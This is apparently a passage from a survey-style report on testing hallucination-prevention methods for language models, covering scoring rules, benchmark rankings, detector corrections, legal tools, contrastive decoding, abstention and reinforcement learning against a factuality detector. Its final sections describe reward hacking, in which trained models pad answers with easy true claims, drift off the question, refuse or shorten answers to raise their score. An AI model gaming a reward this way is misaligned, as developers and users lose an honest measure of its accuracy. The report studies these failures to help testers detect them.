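| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 95% confident |
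|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The first row is ordinary grading. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60 per cent sure should decline.

The scoring rule can change whether a prevention method appears to help. Abstention cut Grok 4's wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 47 to 15 per cent, but it also lowered the score from 49 to 36 when wrong answers carried no penalty. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the method raises the score from 2 to 21, and if it loses 3 points, from −92 to −9. The two versions score equally when the penalty is 13 ÷ 32, or about 0.4 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.29. A developer who wants the model to be at least 30 per cent sure before it answers should therefore prefer the version with the method.

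India's JEE entrance exam penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and earlier hallucination tests have done so too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the test, because developers can't otherwise agree on how cautious a model should be. They also propose using the rule in mainstream tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Once the threshold is stated, a tester can repeat the test at several values. At 0.75, a model whose confidence matches its accuracy should get no more than about a quarter of its attempted answers wrong.

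Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the rule. It treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error alike, and it doesn't account for answers that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail. It also works poorly for long answers, because a biography with one false claim would be marked wrong as a whole. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which depends on the user and the task.

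More fundamentally, the rule can't help a model avoid errors it is sure of. Tan and colleagues found errors that a model repeated in every sample, and a model that is confident in such an answer will give it at any threshold. The penalty will still lower the model's score, which is useful to a tester.

Artificial Analysis has adopted part of the idea. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, a mainstream general ranking of models, gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. A developer that wants to rank well therefore has some reason to reduce bluffing.

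The incentive differs from Kalai and colleagues' because of the denominator of the hallucination rate. For the model with 500 right, 100 wrong and 400 declined answers, a guess raises the index only if it has more than about a 56 per cent chance of being right. Oddly, Fable 5.2's index would fall slightly if it correctly answered another 1 per cent of the questions, all of which it had declined before. The gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent because its denominator would shrink, and that would subtract 0.14 points.

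The company's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has a stricter rule. Models draft legal documents for 120 private tasks, and a document with a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to what Kalai and colleagues want, because the benchmark mainly tests legal work and includes the penalty in its main score.

### Tests by independent organisations

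Most of these question sets come from AI companies or academic researchers. Developers also publish rankings that include their own products, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* pointed out that Google's model led Google's own test. But two OpenAI models topped Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun an independent series of tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People annotated the answers for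 accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Common faults included giving outdated figures as current and presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Standard question sets tend to miss both faults because they use facts that don't change and questions with one answer.

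Daily testing could show a sudden change after a company introduces a prevention method, but that would be weak evidence about the method because the company may change several things in a chatbot at once. Ten weeks of daily answers also cover only 22 questions. Each question is nearly 5 per cent of the test, and asking it 70 times does not show how the chatbot handles other subjects.

Other organisations have covered more ground once:

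- Journalists and other staff from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions in June and July 2025, according to a toolkit from BBC/EBU.
- The Open Data Institute built CitizenQuery-UK from the government website gov.uk. It has over 22,000 questions and answers, and ODI researchers used it to score 11 models on factual accuracy, how often they declined and how much they wrote.
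- Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models about his own life, on which he could judge every claim himself.

An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, shows why tests of prevention should record refusals. In 2025, chatbots answered all of its prompts about false news claims and got 35 per cent wrong. A year earlier, they had declined to answer some of the prompts.

### What the question sets lack

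A prevention test needs questions that the model hasn't seen with their answers. Once a fixed set is public, it can end up in training data, and a developer can unintentionally tune a method to it. Artificial Analysis checked for signs of this by comparing scores on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, the correlation was 0.991, and scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower, so leaked questions don't seem to have raised scores in general. Private questions are a good safeguard for a ranking, but outside researchers can't use them to test a new prevention method. They have to use the public questions or generate new ones, as HalluLens does.

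The questions and test conditions also differ from those in practice. AA-Omniscience tests models without search, though many users have it. A language model wrote the follow-ups in HalluHard and the questions in CitizenQuery-UK. HalluHard requires citations on specialist subjects, so we can't infer from its hallucination rates of 30 to 60 per cent how often the same models mislead people in everyday use.

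In most tests, a model answers each question only once, although it might get the same question wrong on another attempt. In Humanity's First Exam, models answer easy questions repeatedly. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that each of the top 12 models answered at least 99.3 per cent of the questions correctly at least once, but the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered only about 92 per cent correctly every time. Many of the exam's questions involve arithmetic or logic, so the errors are not all hallucinations. Still, if factual answers vary in the same way, a tester who asks each question once will miss some of the errors that a method prevents.

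Paired runs, in which the same model answers the same questions with and without a prevention method, are in the shortest supply. Rankings usually compare finished models, so when Fable 5.2 scores higher than Fable 5.1, nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of the many differences between them is responsible. Artificial Analysis comes closer to a paired run by testing some models at several levels of reasoning effort. When Fable 5.2 went from high to maximum effort, its accuracy rose from 77 to 79 per cent and its net score from 64 to 67, so its wrong answers fell by about one percentage point.

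HalluHard compares results with and without search for only two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open models they tested had no built-in search. None of these benchmarks reports results for a range of methods, such as retrieval, abstention, changed decoding and training, on the same questions, so developers who want to know which method works best on their model have to run the comparison themselves.

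## Comparing a model with and without a prevention method

To compare a model with and without a prevention method, a tester needs questions, a detector and a calibration set, which is a set of answers that people have labelled. The tester uses the calibration set to measure how often the detector is wrong. The set should contain answers from both versions of the model, because the method may have changed the kind of errors the model makes.

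### The procedure

A tester could run the comparison as follows:

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the questions, the criterion for a hallucination and the size of improvement that would count as a success. Apart from the prevention method, keep everything the same in both versions, including the instructions and the rule for picking each word.
2. Ask both versions the same questions.
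3. Pick a few hundred of the questions at random and have people label both versions' answers to them. Shuffle the answers first, so that the labellers don't know which version wrote each one, and hide the detector's verdicts.
4. Run the detector on all the answers. From the labelled ones, calculate its sensitivity and specificity separately for each version.
5. Correct each version's hallucination rate using its own labels, and calculate the difference with a 95 per cent interval.
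6. Beside the hallucination rates, report how many answers were right, how many questions each version declined and how many claims a typical answer contained.

The last step is there because a method can lower the hallucination rate by making the model answer fewer questions or leave out detail.

Hiding the version from the labellers is sometimes difficult, because answers written with retrieval often contain links that reveal the method. The tester can remove the links if the labellers are judging factual correctness, but not if they have to judge whether a cited page supports a claim.

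*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the bootstrap for the interval in step 5. A program draws as many questions as the test contains, at random and allowing repeats, and then recalculates the difference. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The program should keep the two answers to each question together, because a question that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

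### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged rate depends on the true rate and the detector's errors, as an earlier section showed. Solving that equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model with the prevention method has a flagged rate of 22 per cent, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate is 0.12 ÷ 0.7, or 17.1 per cent. But if the method makes errors harder to detect, lowering the sensitivity on these answers to 0.5, the corrected rate is 0.12 ÷ 0.4, or 30 per cent.

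In case (b) earlier, the unmodified model had a flagged rate of 31 per cent and a true rate of 30 per cent. A tester who labels only that model's answers will measure a sensitivity of 0.8 and use it to correct both versions' flagged rates. The estimated hallucination rate will then fall from 30 to 17.1 per cent, although the true rate hasn't changed. This correction increases the error, from a 9-point difference between the flagged rates to almost 13 points between the corrected ones. If the tester labelled answers from each version separately, the corrected rate would be 30 per cent for both.

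Papers on this correction, including those by Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Fiedler, often define a "positive" as a correct answer instead of a hallucination. Their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is called specificity here, and their formula gives the model's accuracy. In their terms, the detector above has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and it accepts 78 per cent of the answers. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.58 ÷ 0.7, or 82.9 per cent, which agrees with a hallucination rate of 17.1 per cent. A tester who combined their specificity of 0.8 with the flagged rate of 22 per cent would wrongly get a hallucination rate of 2.9 per cent.

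### Why the correction can be unstable

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. An error of 1 point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.7, and 10 points when J is 0.1. A detector with a J of 0 flags hallucinations and sound answers at the same rate, so its flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

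The tester also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and the same division magnifies those errors. Lee and colleagues give an interval that takes both sources of error into account. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is:

√[f(1 − f)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/h + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/g] ÷ (s + c − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n unlabelled answers, and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s is estimated from h labelled hallucinations, and the specificity c from g labelled sound answers. The 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

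Suppose people label 200 of the unmodified model's answers and find 60 hallucinations, and the detector checks another 800. If the detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected rate is 30 per cent, plus or minus 8 points. If its sensitivity is 0.5, the margin is almost 15 points.

Chen and colleagues found much wider intervals with weaker judges and fewer labels. They used LLM judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's, with 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90 per cent intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were on average 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100.

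### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flagged rate without using sensitivity or specificity. The tester compares the flagged rate in the calibration set with the hallucination rate that people found there, then adjusts the flagged rate on the other answers by the difference.

In case (b), suppose people label 200 answers from the modified model and find 60 hallucinations. The detector flags 30 of these and 14 sound answers, 44 in total. This is 16 fewer than the number of hallucinations, a shortfall of 8 per cent of the 200 answers. Adding 8 points to the flagged rate of 22 per cent gives the true rate of 30 per cent.

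A refined version called PPI++ gives the detector a weight:

true rate = rate in the labelled answers + weight × (flagged rate in the other answers − flagged rate in the labelled answers)

PPI++ is the same as ordinary prediction-powered inference when the detector's labels have a weight of 1, and it uses only the hand labels when that weight is 0. It chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor detector has little influence on the result. The Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, becomes less precise as the detector gets worse.

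The table shows each method's margin of error for the change in the hallucination rate, calculated using the formulas from these papers. The calculations assume 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled answers from each version.

| Method | Rate falls from 30 to 15%, sensitivity stays at 0.8 | Rate stays at 30%, sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
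| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.9 points | ±16.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 points | ±7.7 points |

(These figures treat the two versions' answers as independent. Using the same questions for both would usually make the margins smaller.)

With this detector, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the detector and counting the hallucinations in the hand-labelled answers, because it uses the labels only to measure the detector's errors and not to estimate the hallucination rate directly. PPI++ is the most precise, but the gain is modest. In the first column, it is about the same as the gain from labelling another 110 answers from each version.

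A better detector would help more. Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of hand labels alone, assuming the detector can check unlimited further answers. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the answers are hallucinated and, by the same formula, about 0.91 when 15 per cent are. They tested seven LLM judges on people's preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

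It is hard to give a general rule for the number of labels needed. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is exactly 0, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. In the table above, with any of the methods, 200 labels from each version are enough to detect a fall from 30 to 15 per cent, but not a fall of 5 points.

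### Using one calibration set for both versions

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to prediction-powered inference because it lets testers reuse labels. The correction still works if the calibration set has a different hallucination rate from the test set, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work in that case, because how much the detector overcounts or undercounts hallucinations depends on how common they are.

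This advantage is of little use when testing a prevention method, because the method may also change sensitivity and specificity. If the tester has to label a random sample from each version anyway, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

Fiedler shows that a shared calibration set can fail badly. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 717 multiple-choice biology questions, about 240 of which were used for calibration. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

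| Estimate | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with labels from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with labels from each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels from each model | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's result with Qwen's labels therefore turned Gemma's 5-point lead into a 33-point deficit, and the interval made that deficit look certain. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the deficit was 22 points. PPI++ was the only method that correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead, and its interval didn't include the true value.

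Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between the models doesn't always reveal the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. But with the shared calibration set, both judges made Gemma look worse, by 9 and 6 points, and neither interval included zero.

These were two different models answering exam questions, and a prevention method may change a model's answers less than replacing the model would. But the error grows in the same way. With a shared calibration set, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, so any part of the raw difference that comes from the detector grows too. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference, its interval and each model's J, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the models.

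### Retrieval in legal research tools

In the tests that follow, researchers mostly didn't need a correction because they read every answer or used questions with known answers. The best-known test of retrieval concerns tools for lawyers. These tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its research tool.

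For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

In the spring of 2024, they put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no sources for its claims. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and gave 85 per cent of them the same grade (κ = 0.77).

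| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated in 43 per cent of its answers, according to a chart from the study in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often, but none had a rate close to zero.

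Many of the errors involved real sources. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, although the Supreme Court overruled that case in 2022. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Court had decided on one point in *Robers v. United States*. Checking that the cited cases exist would not have revealed either error.

The comparison with GPT-4 only roughly measures the effect of retrieval. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, but Magesh and colleagues could not remove retrieval from any of the tools and test the rest unchanged. They also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess more often. With 202 questions, the 10-point gap between GPT-4 and Westlaw's tool has a margin of error of about 9 points. HalluHard isolates the effect of search better by comparing the same model with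 and without it, and its results on legal cases were mixed.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, excluding refusals. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same number of errors per word, about 31 per cent of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination, instead of 21 per cent. By this rough estimate, length accounts for a little under half of the gap in hallucination rates between the two tools.

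The companies disputed the results. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, because the company had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. After the new version appeared, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90 per cent accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers graded each answer in these tests, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had used types of question it rarely or never sees.

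The mix of questions probably explains some of the difference between 42 and 90 per cent. But trick questions can't be the main reason, because the tools were most accurate on questions with a false assumption and hallucinated often on general research questions. Thomson Reuters did not include its questions or grades in its reply, so outsiders can't check the 90 per cent figure. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, as many as one answer in ten could contain a hallucination.

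LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* defends only the company's promise that its linked citations are free of hallucinations. The company does not promise that its answers are perfect, and its promise about citations could be true even if 17 per cent of the answers are hallucinated.

The figures are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the study seems to describe earlier versions of the products. The figures are evidence of what retrieval achieved in 2024 and of the gap between a company's claims and an independent test, but not of how often today's tools hallucinate.

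### Contrastive decoding in models that read images

Contrastive decoding is a way of changing how a model picks each token. Researchers have used it widely in models that answer questions about images, which sometimes mention objects that aren't there. In the version called visual contrastive decoding, the model processes both the original image and a copy blurred with random noise. With the noisy copy, it should rely more on its expectations, such as a fork beside a plate. Subtracting the scores it gives each token in that case should remove the effect of those expectations. At the usual setting:

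adjusted score = 2 × score with the clear image − score with the noisy image

Developers often test such methods on POPE, a set of questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding's improvements on POPE don't come from fewer hallucinations. They compared contrastive decoding with two sham methods that only make the model say "yes" more often. One added the instruction "Answer Yes if possible". The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities.

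The table gives their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, on one part of POPE. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, because half the questions are about absent objects.

| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Absent objects reported as present | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 23.7% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 15.0% |
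| Sham: added instruction | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.6% | 22.2% |
| Sham: close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 4.6% | 16.2% |

Contrastive decoding raised accuracy by 1.5 points, less than one of the sham methods did. With contrastive decoding, the model also reported absent objects almost four times as often. Accuracy rose only because the model had been answering "no" too often, so the extra "yes" answers corrected more mistakes than they caused.

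On another part of POPE, where the model already answered "yes" too often, contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 54.0 to 63.3 per cent and lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent.

Yin and colleagues explain the shift by looking at the model's answers to the noisy images. The noise made the model answer "no" more often rather than hallucinate more objects, so subtracting the noisy-image scores pushed the final answers towards "yes".

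They also found a problem with the baseline in many tests. A model can pick tokens by sampling, which is partly random, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Contrastive decoding usually includes a rule that drops any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. For one question about a mobile phone, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. The rule removes "yes", so the model can no longer pick that wrong answer by chance.

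This helps a model that samples, but so would switching to greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues applied the rule without the contrast and write that the rule accounts for nearly all of visual contrastive decoding's gain. Their figures support this for some models and question sets. For others, the rule alone produced only about half of the gain, and the shift towards "yes" may account for some of the rest.

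In a follow-up with newer models and longer answers, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had three models describe 500 photographs (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*). The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
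| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the probability rule only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

A developer who compared contrastive decoding only with sampling could report a 2.4-point improvement for Qwen. But greedy decoding, which needs no new method, improves the result by 8.4 points.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers of a similar size. LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 51.4 per cent of its descriptions with the random numbers and 57.2 per cent with the real contrast. On POPE, adding the same constant to the model's "yes" score for every question worked better than any of the three contrastive methods they tried, although they chose the constant by trying several on the test questions. A constant contains no information about the image, so it can't be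 correcting particular hallucinations.

CHAIR, the detector Bendre and colleagues used for the descriptions, recognises only 80 kinds of object. If one method led a model to invent more objects outside those 80 kinds, CHAIR would miss them and the method would look better than it is. Bendre and colleagues argue that the limit doesn't affect the comparison because they scored every method in the same way, but that doesn't rule out this error. There is no particular sign that it happened, and the results on POPE, which don't depend on CHAIR, point in the same direction as the CHAIR results.

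The criticism applies to small open models and to the contrastive methods these researchers tested. A newer variant could still work, but developers need to rule out the simpler explanation. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025), which appeared after Yin and colleagues' paper, reports large gains on POPE for a method that contrasts layers of the image-reading part of the model. It also notes that the models answer "no" too often. In that case, a shift towards "yes" raises the score. To show that such a method prevents hallucinations, a developer would have to report false "yes" and false "no" answers separately and compare the method with greedy decoding and a sham method.

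### Abstention

A sham comparison also helps test abstention, because any model that answers fewer questions will give fewer wrong answers. A tester can add one to Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, in which Grok 4 abstained if its two answers to a question disagreed.

The control here is a model that withholds answers at random. With the prevention method, Grok 4 answered 51 per cent of the questions, down from about 96 per cent. If it had withheld answers at random, it would have answered about 26 per cent of the questions correctly and 25 per cent incorrectly. The method left 10 points more correct answers and 10 points fewer incorrect ones, so it withheld wrong answers more often than chance would.

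| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 without the method | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Abstaining at random | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Abstaining when two answers disagree | 36% | 15% | 49% |

This kind of abstention method contains a detector, which a tester can score like any other. This one withheld about 32 of every 47 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 68 per cent. It also withheld about 13 of every 49 right answers, a specificity of 73 per cent. The model had given most of the remaining wrong answers twice, so asking it a third time might not remove many of them.

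A prevention method can also lose more right answers, as Obeso and colleagues' probes did. Among the legal tools, Lexis+ AI answered more than three times as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, though their hallucination rates were nearly the same. A test that reported only hallucinations would have rated them about equal.

If a method only withholds answers and doesn't rewrite them, people also have to label only one calibration set, because the remaining answers are a subset of the unmodified model's answers. The tester still has to recalculate the detector's sensitivity and specificity for the remaining answers, since the errors left after abstention can be harder to detect.

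## Training a model against a detector

In the comparisons above, the tester ran a detector only after the prevention method was in place. Developers can also make the detector part of the method by training the model on its scores with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The trained model may then hallucinate less without retrieval or repeated sampling. But that detector's scores are no longer a fair measure of how well the training worked.

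### How the training works

Most of the studies below use a procedure called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example four or eight.
2. The detector gives each answer a score, called the reward. A simple factuality reward is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each one. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the differences are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1.
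4. The program adjusts the model so that the first answer becomes more likely and the last two less likely. It usually also applies a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original behaviour.
5. The adjusted model answers the next question.

The detector's score is the only information about truth that this training uses. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 answers contain a hallucination. Twenty have a wrong date, which the detector catches 95 per cent of the time, and 10 subtly misread a source, which it catches 20 per cent of the time. The detector flags 21 of the 30. If training removes nine in ten of the wrong dates and none of the misreadings, 12 hallucinated answers remain and the detector flags about 4. The flagged number falls by about 80 per cent, but the true number falls by only 60 per cent. The detector still catches each kind of error at the same rate, but its overall sensitivity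 drops from 70 to 33 per cent because most of the remaining errors are misreadings.

More training could even increase misreadings, because they usually earn the full reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, rewards and quality tend to rise together. Later, the model writes outputs unlike the examples used to build the detector, and the detector's scores are least reliable on those outputs. A calibration set labelled before the model is trained therefore doesn't show how often the detector is wrong afterwards.

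### Raising the score without fixing errors

Some forms of reward hacking work even if the detector judges every claim correctly. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims and 3 are false, a hallucination rate of 30 per cent. If the model adds 20 easy true claims, such as that Paris is in France, the rate falls to 3 in 30, or 10 per cent, but all 3 errors remain.

Besides padding its answers, a model can say less, refuse to answer or drift off the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw their model drift off the question in an early training run. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

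### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to block these loopholes when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 factual prompts. Their reward was:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the detector finds support for. The second term rewards detail. The preference term is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not. The developers set the weights λ and μ.

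Adding 1 to T in the first term already discourages very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5 on this term, and one with fifty scores 0.98. But the term also rewards padding. In the example above, adding 20 supported claims would raise it from 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64, to 27 ÷ 31, or 0.87.

The table gives average results on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

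| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Support and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
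| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A tester who looked only at the share of supported claims would choose the model trained for support and detail, whose answers GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that this model added general statements that had little to do with the question. Including a preference term in the reward largely prevented this. Their headline result, a 23.1-point fall in the hallucination rate, comes from the version with λ set to zero, so only two parts of its reward were active.

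The last row shows why a rate alone isn't enough. With a high weight on detail, the share of supported claims is about the same as with no detail term, but a typical answer contains 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8.

Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims during training, while the final test used the smaller specialised models of the original VeriScore. But both versions use the same method and search Google for evidence, so they could accept the same common mistakes.

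### All-or-nothing rewards

Padding an answer with extra facts can't make up for an error if a single error reduces the reward to 0. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scored an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicted the evidence and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, an answer with 3 errors still scores 0 if the model adds 20 facts.

Each training prompt had up to ten web pages stored in advance. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole answer with the eight most relevant passages. It was instructed to accept details that the passages did not mention, so an invented detail could pass if no passage contradicted it.

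On Qwen3-8B, they compared this reward with reinforcement learning using VeriScore, which gives partial credit, and with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. The first two columns show hallucination rates, and the third is a score for the general quality of the model's answers.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
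|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference training | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward was clearly better than the VeriScore reward on biographies, but the two were almost equal on WildHallucinations, which covers people, places and other subjects. The all-or-nothing reward's more consistent advantage was that answer quality hardly changed. The comparison doesn't test the best version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, because the VeriScore reward here apparently had no preference term. The researchers also stopped a training run if the model's score fell by more than 10 per cent on any test of general ability. They therefore chose the final models partly by their scores on these tests, which include AlpacaEval, so those scores aren't fully independent evidence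 about the models.

After training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims, down from 30.0. This wasn't reward hacking, because the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5.

Refusals are a greater risk with this reward, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so scores 1, the same as a right answer. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages refusals. Even so, on PopQA, a set of short questions, the trained model's refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. Wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of the questions, and right ones from about 20 to 18 per cent. If the original model had withheld the same number of answers at random, about 10 per cent would have been right and 35 per cent wrong. With a weaker drift penalty, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers,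 and tripling that penalty prevented this.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini graded the long answers and marked a claim wrong if the evidence did not support it. This rule is stricter than the one used in training, so the model could not have improved its score by inventing claims that the passages never mention.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward, with small deductions for bad formatting and uninformative answers. The models still learned to make fewer claims. The table shows the average number of claims per answer from Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy rates.

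| Test | Supported claims, before and after | Unsupported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a document) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

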